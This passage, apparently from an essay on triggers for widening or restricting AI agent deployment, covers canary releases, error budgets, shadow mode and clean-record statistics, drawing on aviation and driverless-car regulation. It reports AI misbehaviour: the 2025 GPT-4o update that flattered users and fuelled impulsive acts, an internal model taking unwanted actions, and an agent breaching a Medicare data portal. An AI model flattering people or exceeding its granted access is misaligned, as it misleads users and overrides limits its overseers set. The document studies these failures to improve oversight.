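How easily a company can manipulate the number depends on which way it wants the number to go. Few companies would turn away $100 million in sales to avoid publishing a safety framework, so revenue is a fairly robust protective trigger. Including affiliates stops a company from splitting itself up to stay under the threshold. With a permissive trigger, the company wants a higher number and can get one without lying, for example by cutting the price or bundling the product with something popular. Tesla's award prevents some of this by excluding free trials and averaging over three months, but a subscription sold at a steep discount still counts in full.

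A company's size tracks its exposure, but not closely. A company that performs 500 million tasks at $1 each earns $500 million. If it cuts the price to ten cents and performs 5 billion tasks, its revenue stays the same while its exposure grows tenfold. User counts have a similar problem, because a person who asks a chatbot for a recipe and a person who leaves a hundred agents running overnight each count as one user.

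Even a perfect measure of exposure would make a bad permissive trigger by itself. Suppose a company can accept ten uncaught failures a month. At 10,000 actions a month, it can tolerate one uncaught failure per 1,000 actions. At 100,000 actions, it can tolerate only one per 10,000. As usage grows, the system and its checks have to work better, so growth is a bad reason to relax the checks. A protective trigger based on exposure instead adds safeguards as the potential for harm increases.

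### What paying customers know

The argument from customer demand deserves more attention because it is the only one of the four that bears on the failure rate. Customers use a system for real work, under conditions an evaluator might never think to test, and with their own money at stake. If an agent kept paying forged invoices, the company using it would notice the losses and cancel. Ten thousand contract renewals would therefore be evidence based on a great deal of unpublished experience.

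This reasoning works when the customer suffers the harm, notices it soon and can trace it to the system, as with routine payment errors. It works poorly for rare disasters. If an agent ruins one customer in a thousand each year, the other 999 have no reason to leave, so the renewal rate stays high.

The heart drugs that the CAST trial found to be deadly had been popular with trained doctors who cared about the outcome and saw their patients regularly. But heart attack survivors sometimes die even without the drugs, so no single doctor could easily tell that the drugs caused some of the deaths.

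Customers can also judge only the stage they are paying for. A renewed subscription to FSD (Supervised) is weak evidence of how the car would drive without supervision, and so is a supervised safety record.

The harm may also fall on people who are not customers, such as a pedestrian hit by a robotaxi, and so may not reduce revenue or user counts. A fraudster who uses an AI model to write scam messages is more likely to renew a subscription the better the model works. SB 53 defines catastrophic risk to include expert-level help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Nearly all the victims of such an attack would be people who had bought nothing from the developer, while the attacker would be a paying customer.

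Falling demand is more informative than steady demand. If a tenth of an agent's business customers cancel within a month, the developer's tests may have missed a problem, though a competitor might just have cut its prices. A sudden rise in cancellations could therefore serve as a protective trigger for an investigation. The rise would come after some of the harm, so it could only supplement earlier warnings.

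### Models with no customers

A powerful model used only inside the company that built it has no paying users. Developers do plan for such models. OpenAI's 2025 terms with Microsoft, for example, mention "models intended for internal deployment or research only". A developer might let one write code, run experiments and manage the company's computers, taking a million actions a day. The model would bring in no revenue, and its only users would be a few hundred employees. But its exposure would be high, and its failures could be severe because it would work on the systems that the company uses to build and test later models.

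SB 53 covers part of this problem by requiring companies that are large because of their other products to report to the state on the risks of internal use. A developer with no revenue is exempt from that requirement, and if it releases nothing, it doesn't have to publish a transparency report either. This is a realistic business plan. In 2024, the startup Safe Superintelligence announced that its first product would be a safe superintelligence and that it would do nothing else until then. A company that followed such a plan could train a model using far more than 10^26 operations and still avoid the heavier duties in both California and New York.

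Revenue and user-count triggers can also miss a free model if its developer publishes the weights, the numbers that make it work. Anyone can then download them and run the model on their own computers, so the developer may earn little and has no reliable way to count the users.

### Which terms size measures

In terms of the expected-harm formula, the measures compare as follows:

| Measure | What it captures | What it misses |
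|---|---|---|
| Group revenue over $500 million | Ability to bear safety duties; exposure, roughly | Failure rate, catch rate, severity, internal use by companies with little revenue |
| 45 million monthly users | Exposure, as people reached | Failure rate, catch rate, severity, how much each person uses the service |
| 10,000 registered business users | Exposure, as businesses reached | Failure rate, catch rate, severity, what each business does with the model |
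| Capacity to earn about $100 billion in profit | Commercial value | All four terms |
| 10 million FSD subscriptions | Exposure, as subscriptions sold | Crash rate, severity, miles driven, whether anyone is supervising |
| 1 million robotaxis | Exposure, as cars with no driver inside | Crash rate, severity, miles driven, the amount of remote supervision |

A company can still use its size figures by multiplying them by failure and catch rates it has measured separately. It can also control exposure directly, such as by giving a new version to 1% of users first.

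## Gradual rollouts in software

Software companies often release a new version of a product to a small share of users first and increase that share if the version performs well. The company sets the share directly and uses other measurements as triggers for changing it. These triggers normally control exposure rather than autonomy, since a new version of an online shop, for example, acts no more independently than the old one. A trigger is permissive if it lets the version spread to more users and protective if it stops the spread or withdraws the version.

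### Canary releases

Engineers call the first small release a canary, after the caged birds that miners took underground because gas overcame them before it overcame people. Google's *Canarying Releases*, a handbook chapter, describes a process that goes roughly like this:

1. Engineers send a small share of traffic, such as 5%, to the new version. The old version handles the rest and serves as the control.
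2. Both versions run at the same time for a set period. Comparing the new version with last week's figures for the old one is risky, because people use a service differently on different days.
3. A program compares a few metrics for the two versions, such as the share of requests that fail and the time each response takes.
4. If the canary does much worse, the program pauses the release and sends all traffic back to the old version (a rollback), or it alerts an engineer.
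5. If the two versions perform about equally well, the new one gets a larger share of traffic, and the comparison starts again.

Google gives the example of a new version that fails 20% of requests. Sending it only 5% of traffic, as a canary, keeps the overall error rate at 1% instead of the 20% a full release would cause. But 1% can look like ordinary noise, so engineers have to look at each version's error rate separately.

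Google recommends using at most about a dozen metrics and choosing those that best indicate problems users would notice, such as failed requests and slow responses. Processor use is a worse choice because it can rise without affecting users. Strict limits on noisy metrics cause false alarms, which may lead operators to ignore the canary or switch it off. Early stages should rely on unmistakable signs of trouble, such as crashes, and leave subtler metrics for when the canary is larger.

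Companies that use canaries report good results. According to Davidovich and Chamley's *Canary analysis*, the navigation app Waze estimates that canaries can prevent a quarter of its incidents. CloudKitchens' *Deployment Confidence in Era of AI Coding* reports that canaries blocked more than 1,100 bad releases in the third quarter of 2025, though it doesn't estimate how many would have harmed users. Neither figure comes from a controlled comparison, but both are plausible because many software faults are frequent and easy to detect.

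Some companies release AI agents in the same way. *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale* (Gupta, Pacheco and colleagues, 2026) describes how the bank Nubank tested ten versions of an agent that answers questions about undelivered cards. Each version started with 1% of traffic and later received more. For its rollouts, the bank monitors customer satisfaction, errors, transfers to human staff and the share of requests that customers resolve without staff. The agent's satisfaction score rose by 37 percentage points over the first version, which could only look up information or transfer the customer to a person.

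### Error budgets

A canary judges one release, whereas an error budget limits how much a service may fail over a whole period. The team first sets a target, such as handling 99.9% of requests successfully. The budget is whatever the target leaves over:

Error budget = 1 − target = 1 − 0.999 = 0.1%

A 99.9% target allows about 43 minutes of complete failure in a 30-day month. For a service that receives a million requests in that time, it allows 1,000 errors. In *Solving Reliability Fears With Service Level Objectives*, a talk published by Datadog, a Google speaker explains that the target isn't 100% because each further gain in reliability costs much more than the last and slows the team down, while users notice less and less difference.

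*Example Error Budget Policy* (Thurgood, 2018) requires the team behind a game service to halt all releases except security fixes and repairs for the most urgent faults if the service has exceeded its error budget over the preceding four weeks. Releases resume once the service is back within its target. A single incident that uses more than 20% of the budget requires a written review and at least one top-priority fix. The chief technology officer settles disputes about the budget calculation.

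This rule is a well-specified protective trigger, with a measurement, a threshold and someone to resolve disagreements. Thurgood attributes roughly 70% of outages to changes, so halting releases is a sensible remedy. While budget remains, the rule is also a permissive trigger that lets developers keep releasing. This gives developers who want to launch new features a reason to care about reliability.

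A canary release makes the error budget last longer by sending only a small share of traffic to the new version. A version that fails 20% of requests would use up a monthly error budget of 0.1% in 3.6 hours if it served all traffic. At 5% of traffic, it would take three days.

A strict error budget policy is harder to follow when one bad day uses up the whole month's budget, because releases then freeze for a month. Google Cloud (2018) concedes that this may not be acceptable in practice and asks teams in that position to at least slow their releases drastically. Some flexibility is sensible for a game, but a company that adopts error budgets for agents should decide in advance who can waive the freeze and on what grounds.

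Two other features of error budgets fit agents poorly. The budget counts every error equally, whether a page failed to load or a customer paid twice. It also depends on detecting errors, which is easy when a web server returns an error code, but an agent that pays a forged invoice records a successful payment. Less careful checking would therefore reduce the number of errors recorded, just as it would lower the correction rate.

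### Shadow mode

A canary's failures affect real users. Shadow mode avoids this by recording the new system's decisions without carrying them out. *Trust Before Autonomy* proposes it for agents that interpret satellite images, and *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) places it after simulator tests and before a limited canary. Google describes a similar technique for ordinary software, called traffic teeing, in which engineers copy live requests to the new version and discard its answers.

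The company from the invoice example could run its agent in shadow mode for a month. The clerk would pay the thousand invoices as usual while the agent recorded which ones it would have paid. If they disagreed on twelve, a manager could investigate those and count the agent's mistakes. The company could then estimate the agent's failure rate without being exposed to its mistakes. *Governed Capability Evolution* (2026) requires a comparison like this before promotion, so shadow results serve as a permissive trigger.

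If the same forged invoices fooled both the agent and the clerk, the two would not disagree about them, and the estimate would be too low. Shadow mode also can't test what happens after an action. If the agent would have emailed a supplier about a missing order number, no email goes out and no reply arrives, so the rest of its work on that invoice remains untested. The company must also disconnect the agent from its payment tools, or it might pay every bill twice. Google similarly warns that sending artificial traffic to a billing system could start charging real customers.

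### Failures too rare for a small canary

Suppose a service handles a million sessions a day and gives a new version 1% of them for one day. If the new version causes one serious failure per 100,000 sessions, the chance that its 10,000 sessions include none is:

(1 − 1/100,000)^10,000 ≈ 0.905

The canary would show no serious failures about 90% of the time, but the same version would cause about ten a day after a full release. Exposing only a small share of traffic limits the harm, but it also limits the evidence. A fault that affects one session in 100 would appear about 100 times in the same canary, so canaries detect common faults much better than rare ones.

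Extending the canary to 30 days at 1% would raise the chance of seeing at least one failure to about 95%. But Google points out that a team that releases daily can't run each canary for a week, and it strongly advises against overlapping canaries.

A single failure may be weak evidence against a new version, because the old version might have the same fault. If the old version failed once per 100,000 sessions and the new one failed twice as often, engineers would need roughly a million sessions on the new version to have a better than 80% chance of detecting the difference with a standard statistical test. A service with a million sessions a day would take 100 days to collect that many at 1% of traffic.

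Small losses of quality are also hard to detect. In spring 2026, three changes to Claude Code made its work worse. Anthropic explained that each change affected a different part of the traffic on a different schedule, so the complaints were at first hard to distinguish from normal variation. According to InfoQ (2026), Anthropic's tests were too narrow to detect a 3% drop in quality after one change to the model's instructions, and many staff had been using versions that differed from the public one. Anthropic promised broader tests, gradual rollouts and soak periods, in which a change runs for a while before it spreads further.

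### The 2025 ChatGPT sycophancy release

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because it had made the model sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The update didn't give the model more autonomy, so the decision to launch depended on a permissive trigger for wider use.

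OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One of them rewarded the model in training for the kinds of responses that users gave a thumbs-up. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

Before launch, OpenAI had four kinds of evidence:

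- **Offline tests** covered mathematics, coding, chat performance, personality and general usefulness. The results generally looked good, including those on behaviour.
- **Safety tests** could block a launch, but they mostly concerned malicious users and high-stakes topics such as suicide. No test in the launch process tracked sycophancy.
- **An A/B test** gave the new version to a small number of users and compared their ratings, preferences and usage with those for the old one. The results suggested that users liked the update.
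- **Expert testers** spent time talking with the model, in what OpenAI calls "vibe checks". Some said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off.

*What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation, reports that OpenAI had narrowed many candidate versions down to a handful that scored highest on intelligence and safety. Four employees said that in A/B tests, users preferred the responses of one of these versions, known internally as HH, and were more likely to return to it daily.

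The two accounts differ on how clear the testers' warning was. OpenAI says that its testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy and that some were more concerned about tone and style. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found HH too eager to validate users and prolong the conversation. According to three employees, the team created a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. If this is right, OpenAI's staff had identified the problem before launch. In both accounts, OpenAI gave more weight to users' reactions than to testers' doubts, and later called this "the wrong call".

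The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and reached everyone on Friday. OpenAI monitored usage and feedback over the weekend and concluded by Sunday that the model was not behaving as it should. Late that night, it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the sycophancy. On Monday it started a full rollback, which took about 24 hours. Staff used their judgement in deciding on the rollback, and OpenAI mentions no threshold that would have triggered it automatically.

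The rollback did not fully solve the problem. OpenAI returned to GG, a late-March version, to keep its gains in mathematics, science and coding. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that GG was also too sycophantic, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said the same of "the last couple of" updates. A canary that compared HH only with GG would have measured just the increase in sycophancy, not how sycophantic GG already was. Google recommends checking absolute targets as well as the difference between versions, partly because both versions can get worse together.

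A slower rollout might have exposed fewer people to the sycophantic version, since some users complained immediately. A larger A/B test with the same metrics would probably only have made OpenAI more confident in the wrong answer, because users preferred that version. The test also was not an independent check on the training, because OpenAI had trained the model partly on thumbs-up ratings and then used similar ratings to help decide whether to launch it.

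Under OpenAI's revised launch rules, problems with hallucination, deception, reliability or personality can block a launch. OpenAI committed to blocking launches based on qualitative evidence or imperfect measurements, even when A/B tests look good. It added tests for sycophancy to its launch process and promised to give expert testing more weight. For some releases, it planned an earlier "alpha" phase for users who volunteer to give feedback. It also said it would announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations.

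These rules give testers a stronger protective trigger but don't settle how much a company should trust engagement. In *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (August 2025), OpenAI says it doesn't measure success by time spent. It does track whether users return daily, weekly or monthly, because it regards their return as evidence that ChatGPT is useful. That October, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the head of ChatGPT warned staff of intense competition and linked to a memo with a goal of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year.

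Return rates can be a misleading measure of benefit. OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology followed 981 people for a month and found that the heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Heavy use may not have caused those outcomes, since lonely people may talk to a chatbot more. But a metric that counts heavy users' daily return as a success won't show that they are doing badly.

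In September 2026, OpenAI halted the rollout of an advanced model over safety concerns, according to AsiaOne's *Altman unveils 'always-on' AI agent after OpenAI shelves model over safety concerns* (2026). The timing was commercially awkward because OpenAI presented a new line of always-on agents the next day.

### Canary releases for agents

Small steps and automatic rollback carry over well to agents. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) suggests protective triggers based on data leaks and unusual patterns of tool use. *Governed Capability Evolution* allows milder responses than a full rollback, such as returning an agent to shadow mode or restricting it to lower-risk settings.

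OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a similar sequence for the internal release of a model built to work alone for long periods. OpenAI first gave a limited group of staff access and monitored the model's work. When the model took unwanted actions that earlier tests had not captured, OpenAI paused access, turned the failures into new tests, and improved the model and its safeguards. It then replayed some of the earlier situations and restored limited access. The first release was useful because it was small enough to stop and because OpenAI monitored more than user satisfaction.

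A canary can also test a change of autonomy. The invoice company could let its agent pay a random 1% of invoices without approval while the clerk kept approving the rest. This would provide evidence about how the agent performs without the clerk, which a clean record from the approval stage does not. But a canary this small can easily miss errors. With a thousand invoices a month, it covers ten payments, and if the agent gets one in 200 wrong, all ten will be correct about 95% of the time. To expect even two or three bad payments a month, the company would have to let the agent pay half the invoices without approval, which is too many for a cautious first step.

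Rollback is also less effective for agents than for web pages. Lonkar (2026), in *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents*, notes that it restores a system's configuration but can't reverse what the system has already done in the outside world. The invoice company can switch back to an older agent in minutes, but it may never recover the money sent to a forger. It could hold each payment for a day to give a protective trigger time to work. Nubank reduces the problem by not letting its agents make unconstrained or irrevocable decisions about credit or debt, so its experience provides little evidence about the safety of agents that do make such decisions.

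A canary can also miss harms that take longer to appear than the test lasts. If an agent skips a supplier's bill, the supplier might not complain for 60 days, long after a three-day canary has ended and the new version has reached everyone. *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (2026) observes that most research on canaries has concerned software judged on engagement or system metrics. Few formal studies have examined AI models whose inputs change during the test.

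Some customer metrics can improve without the agent getting better. Gupta and colleagues warn that a company can raise its agent's satisfaction score by transferring hard cases and frustrated customers to human staff. Nubank therefore also tracks how many requests customers resolve without staff. Across versions of its card-delivery agent, higher offline test scores went with higher satisfaction, which suggests that the tests predict what customers will like. The tests may be less good at predicting harm. Customers take the satisfaction survey right after the conversation, when they may still be pleased with a confident but wrong answer.

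## Incident-free time

A canary that runs for one day can easily miss a failure that happens once in 100,000 sessions. The obvious remedy is to run the system longer and measure the time without a recorded harm. This measure can serve as a permissive trigger, which lets the system advance after a set time without an incident, or as a protective trigger, which restarts the count, halts the system or sends it back a stage when an incident occurs.

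### The rule of three

Suppose the invoice agent gets each payment wrong with probability p, independently of the others. The chance that it makes n payments without a failure is (1 − p)^n. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, statisticians set this chance to 5% and solve for p:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3

p ≈ 3/n

By the rule of three, after n independent trials with no failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n. The bound is the value of p that solves (1 − p)^n = 0.05, and the approximation works because ln(1 − p) is very close to −p when p is small. After 1,000 payments without an error, the agent's underlying error rate could still be about 0.3% at this bound. After 3,000, the bound falls to about 0.1%.

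An agent with a failure rate above the 3/n bound would produce such a clean record less than 5% of the time. The agent's true failure rate may be lower than the bound, or even zero, since a perfect agent with the same record would have the same bound. The probability that the failure rate is below the bound isn't necessarily 95%, because it also depends on what else is known about the agent.

### California's test miles

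According to Sidley, California will be the only state to require driverless vehicles to complete a set number of test miles before advancing to the next phase: 50,000 per phase for light vehicles and 500,000 for heavy ones.

If a light vehicle covers 50,000 miles without a crash, the upper bound on its crash rate is 60 per million miles. Police-reported crashes on American roads in 2022 involved about 3.3 vehicles per million miles driven, according to robotaxi company Waymo's safety data page. A crash-free test phase is therefore compatible with a crash rate 18 times the human rate. For heavy vehicles, the bound is 6 per million miles, still nearly twice the average for all vehicles.

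Deaths are much rarer than crashes, so the test miles provide even weaker evidence about them. The US rate in 2025 was 1.10 deaths per 100 million miles, according to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration's release *Trump’s Transportation Department Announces Record-Low Traffic Deaths & Fatality Rates in 2025*. The upper bound on the death rate is about 5,500 times the US rate after 50,000 clean miles and about 550 times after 500,000.

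An average human driver has about an 85% chance of driving 50,000 miles without a police-reported crash. A driver who crashes three times as often still has a 61% chance, so a crash-free test phase of that length hardly distinguishes between them.

The miles don't have to be free of incidents, either. The revised draft rules that the California DMV published in January 2026 ask for a minimum number of autonomous miles, along with reports of any collisions, system failures and hard braking. The DMV reported in February that companies with testing permits drove more than 9 million miles in California in the year to November 2025. That is about 50,000 miles every two days.

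The first 50,000 miles also have a safety driver on board. If that driver prevents 95% of the crashes the car would otherwise have, the bound on the unsupervised crash rate is 20 times as high, at 1,200 per million miles. Miles from the driverless phase don't need this adjustment.

The mileage requirement still helps filter out cars with frequent faults. A car that crashes every 10,000 miles on average has less than a 1% chance of completing a driverless phase without a crash. But most of the evidence that a car is safe has to come from its safety case, which the DMV examines separately. Before it allows deployment, the DMV must be satisfied that the system poses no "unreasonable risk", but the rules don't define that term, according to the law blog Inside Global Tech.

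### Hundreds of millions of miles

In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the research institute RAND, Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock asked how far driverless cars would have to travel to prove themselves. Human drivers had killed about 1.09 people per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that its death rate was no higher, a fleet would need:

n ≈ 3 ÷ (1.09 / 100,000,000) ≈ 275 million miles without a death

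A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to drive enough miles to bound its death rate. At the time, no developer had logged more than about 1.3 million autonomous miles. Estimating the death rate to within 20% would take about 8.8 billion miles, because the fleet would have to be involved in nearly a hundred deaths. Injuries are more common, at 77 per 100 million miles in 2013, so a fleet could show that it matches that rate with about 3.9 million injury-free miles.

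Ten years later, Waymo has driven almost the distance in Kalra and Paddock's calculation. By the end of June 2026, its cars had covered 271.3 million miles with no human driver in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo compares their crash rates with those of human drivers in the same areas:

| Outcome of the crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference |
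|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |

Waymo counts its own crashes from the reports that federal rules require, regardless of who was at fault. For the human rates, it uses police records from the same counties and gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most. It also raises the human rate for injury crashes because people don't report about 32% of them to the police. It doesn't adjust the human rates for serious-injury or airbag-deployment crashes, which probably makes Waymo look worse in those comparisons.

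The comparison has limits. The human drivers include drunk and tired ones, so Waymo has beaten the average driver rather than a careful one. Its method doesn't adjust for the time of day, and none of the five cities gets much snow. Analysts have also pointed out that the cars use only city roads that Waymo has mapped in advance (Quartz, 2026). But the differences are large, and other researchers can check them because Waymo publishes the data.

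The evidence on deaths is weaker. At the national rate, human drivers would have caused about three deaths over the same distance, and Waymo's comparison groups deaths with serious injuries. In January 2025, a speeding driver in San Francisco hit several stopped vehicles, including an empty Waymo car, and one person died. Waymo did not cause that crash, but its method counts crashes regardless of fault. One death raises the upper bound on the death rate from 3/n to about 4.7/n, or 1.7 per 100 million miles, which is above the human average. The drop in serious injuries makes a high death rate unlikely, but serious injuries are only a surrogate measure for deaths.

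Waymo decides before deployment whether each software release is safe enough, using a set of approval criteria and a safety case. It later uses the crash data to check whether that process works, not as its permissive trigger.

### Adding other evidence

In 1993, Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini examined how much testing can prove about software that must almost never fail. For some aircraft systems, the target was at most one catastrophic failure per billion hours of flight, or about 114,000 years. They showed that if you start with no particular view of a system's failure rate and it runs for t hours without failing, you should give it roughly even odds of lasting another t hours. A year without failure therefore gives you roughly even odds of a second such year, and is poor evidence about the next thousand years.

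Stronger claims need other evidence, such as a simple design, mathematical proofs about the code or experience with similar systems. Strigini, Littlewood and others later developed conservative Bayesian inference, a method for combining such evidence with a clean record. In 2020, Xingyu Zhao and colleagues applied it to driverless cars.

An assessor doesn't have to describe her beliefs about the failure rate in full. She only states her confidence, θ, that the rate is no higher than some low value, ε. The method then assumes the least favourable set of beliefs that fits this statement. If she wants to know whether the rate is at or below an acceptable level, p, then after n miles without a failure:

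Odds that the rate is acceptable ≥ θ/(1 − θ) × e^((p − ε) × n)

Suppose a regulator has studied a car's engineering and is 90% sure that its death rate is at most a tenth of the human average. To become 95% sure that it is no worse than the average, she needs about 75 million miles without a death, instead of the 272 million that the rule of three requires at the 2025 death rate. If she starts out only 50% sure, she needs about 300 million, so her earlier evidence doesn't reduce the miles she needs.

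California's 50,000 miles would raise the regulator's confidence from 90% to about 90.004%, so nearly all of her confidence would still come from the engineering evidence. The method guards against optimistic assumptions about the details of her beliefs, but it can't check whether she was right to start at 90%. If that figure is too high, the result will be too.

### Engine shutdowns and ETOPS

Aviation has a permissive trigger that uses a fleet's record well. Extended-range twin-engine operational performance standards (ETOPS) limit how far twin-engine airliners may fly from an airport where they could land. From 1953, US rules generally kept them within 60 minutes of such an airport at single-engine speed. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) began allowing 120 minutes in 1985 and 180 minutes in 1988, which opened most ocean routes.

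The measurement is how often engines shut down in flight, averaged over 12 months across every aircraft in the world with the same combination of airframe and engine. Current US rules set these limits:

| Permitted distance from an airport | Maximum shutdowns per 1,000 engine hours | Equivalent to one shutdown per |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 120 minutes | 0.05 | 20,000 hours |
| Up to 180 minutes | 0.02 | 50,000 hours |
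| More than 180 minutes | 0.01 | 100,000 hours |

A manufacturer seeking approval based on service experience normally needs 250,000 engine hours across the fleet. At a rate of 0.02 shutdowns per 1,000 hours, the fleet would have about five shutdowns in that time, so the FAA can estimate the rate from actual failures instead of inferring it from their absence.

Shutdown rates measured at one stage also apply well to the next, because an engine is about as likely to fail three hours from an airport as one hour from it. Crews can hardly overlook a shutdown, and it usually hurts nobody because the aircraft can fly on its other engine, so the record contains many failures but few disasters. Shutdown rates also serve as a protective trigger, since an airline whose rate rises above a set limit must investigate and report to the FAA.

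An AI agent would need a similar kind of failure, one that is common, visible and mostly harmless but has the same causes as the dangerous kind. For the invoice agent, this might be a payment that the bank rejects because the account number and the supplier's name don't match.

### Time without a count of actions

Clean records are often reported as "ninety days without an incident," which omits how many tasks the agent performed. If the invoice agent made 3,000 payments in those 90 days, the upper bound on its failure rate is 0.1%, but if it made 30, the bound is about 10%. A vendor that wants its agent promoted could therefore reach 90 days by keeping it idle or giving it only easy invoices.

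Counting actions solves the first problem. Safe-SDL, a framework for automated laboratories, calls for hundreds of successful operations, although 300 would only put an upper bound of 1% on the failure rate. Utah's prescription pilot uses a threshold of 250 patients, which would give a bound of 1.2% if the system made no mistakes. The January draft of California's rules requires test miles throughout the conditions in which the car will operate, so that companies can't choose only easy work.

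Even a count of actions can mislead if an incident only restarts it. Suppose the invoice company promotes its agent after 1,000 clean payments in a row. An agent that gets one payment in 200 wrong has less than a 1% chance of reaching 1,000 on its first attempt. But if the company keeps restarting the count, the agent will eventually succeed, after about 30,000 payments on average. By then it will have made about 150 bad payments, none of which appear in its current streak. ETOPS avoids this by using a rate that counts every shutdown over the past 12 months.

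### Changed models and new settings

The rule of three assumes that all n trials tested the same system. If the invoice company replaces the model behind its agent every month, a year without failures covers 12,000 payments split among twelve different agents. The bound on their average failure rate is 0.025%, but the bound on the newest agent's failure rate is 0.3%, based on its own 1,000 payments.

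Resetting incident-free time to zero after every small update would be wasteful. A company could keep part of the accumulated time if it has good reason to think the new version is no worse, for example because it has replayed old cases through both versions. But it should justify this explicitly, since even a minor update can introduce a fault.

Under the January draft of California's rules, a company with a driverless testing permit would have had to drive another 25,000 miles with a safety driver (250,000 for heavy vehicles) before making any of seven kinds of change, including a new area, a new type of road, a much higher top speed, different hours and a new vehicle model. The list did not include new driving software. The final rules still list seven changes, according to Inside Global Tech.

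The California DMV had also planned to require an updated safety case within ten business days of any material change to the information it covers. It dropped this requirement after commenters said that "material" was unclear and that reporting every change would be a burden, according to its *Final Statement of Reasons*. It can still ask for a new description of the safety case. A company could therefore replace much of the software that drives the car without any more test miles, although it would need more test miles before it could operate on an extra day of the week.

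The Silicon Valley Leadership Group, a business association, said some of the listed changes, including different hours and a few extra local roads, seemed arbitrary. That objection is reasonable for a few similar roads but not for hours, because crash rates are generally higher late at night.

New settings can change the risk a great deal. In Waymo's data, human drivers have 1.95 injury crashes per million miles in Phoenix and 6.71 in San Francisco. Waymo's own rate varies less, from 0.52 in Austin to 0.86 in Los Angeles, which is some evidence that its record carries over between cities. Waymo still put a specialist back in the vehicle when it began driving a new car, the Hyundai IONIQ 5, in July 2026. That month it also announced plans to carry only employees at first in four new cities. Both steps return the system to an earlier stage for the part of the job that has changed.

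### Failures with a shared cause

The rule of three also assumes that trials are independent. Suppose the invoice agent's 3,000 clean payments went to 60 suppliers, 50 payments each, and the agent reads a given supplier's invoices either always correctly or always wrongly. The company has then tested only 60 independent cases, so the upper bound on the share of suppliers whose invoices the agent misreads is 5% rather than 0.1%.

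Driverless cars share software, maps and remote staff, so one unusual event can affect many of them at once. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo cars encountered thousands of dark traffic lights. The cars could treat these as four-way stops but sometimes sent remote staff a request for confirmation. So many requests arrived at once that replies were slow, and stationary cars blocked traffic. Millions of ordinary miles had provided little evidence about this problem because the requests had rarely arrived together.

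The aviation industry learned the same lesson from engine failures. If each engine on a twin-engine jet shuts down 0.02 times per 1,000 hours, the chance that one fails during a ten-hour flight and the other fails in the next three hours is about one in 40 million. That figure assumes the failures are independent, which they may not be. In 1983, mechanics serviced all three engines of an Eastern Air Lines jet and left the same oil seals off each one. All three engines stopped over the sea near Miami, and the crew restarted one just in time to land. ETOPS rules therefore limit when airlines can have the same mechanic do the same work on both engines during one maintenance visit.

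### Incidents nobody detects or reports

A clean record can also mean that nobody noticed the failures. If a company learns of only a share d of its agent's failures, the upper bound becomes:

p ≈ 3/(n × d)

If the invoice company would notice only one in five bad payments, 3,000 payments with no known errors give an upper bound on the error rate of 0.5% rather than 0.1%. The company can estimate the detection rate, d, by planting errors and counting how many are noticed.

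Sometimes the company knows about an incident but the decision-maker doesn't. On August 10, 2023, the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates paid rides, allowed Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, to charge fares throughout San Francisco at any hour. The city's fire chief had objected that driverless cars had obstructed her crews dozens of times. Many of those incidents involved no collision, so a crash record would have left them out.

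On October 2, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car hit her and stopped, then dragged her about 20 feet while trying to pull over. The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on October 24. One reason it gave was that Cruise had not shown it the video of the dragging at their first meeting. Cruise said it had shown the full video. In 2024 the company admitted to federal prosecutors that it had filed a false report about the crash with NHTSA.

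More honest reporting would have made the protective trigger work sooner, but no crash record could have settled the decision in August. When Cruise recalled its software that November, it estimated that the fault would cause a similar crash, with a risk of serious injury, once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Its cars had covered about 5 million miles without a driver. A fleet with this fault would have a 61% to 95% chance of driving that far without such a crash.

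The delay in discovering an incident can be much longer for AI agents, whose actions may leave no visible damage. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The government did not learn of the breach until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". If the government had been counting incident-free months before giving such agents more access, it would have wrongly included the months between the breach and its discovery.

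One safeguard is to collect reports from people who don't work for the developer. Since July 2026, police in California have been able to issue a notice when a driverless car breaks a traffic law. The manufacturer must then notify the DMV within 72 hours, or 24 if the officer saw a potential danger to others, according to Sidley. The DMV can respond by limiting a fleet's size, speed or area instead of suspending the permit, which makes it easier to act on a minor incident before a serious one happens.

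### Laxity and near misses

A long clean record may even increase the risk. The sociologist Diane Vaughan coined the phrase "normalization of deviance" in her study of the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart after launch in 1986, killing its crew of seven. On several earlier flights, hot gas had damaged the rubber seals in the booster rockets. Engineers first saw the damage as a departure from the design, but as shuttles kept returning safely, they and their managers came to treat it as an acceptable risk.

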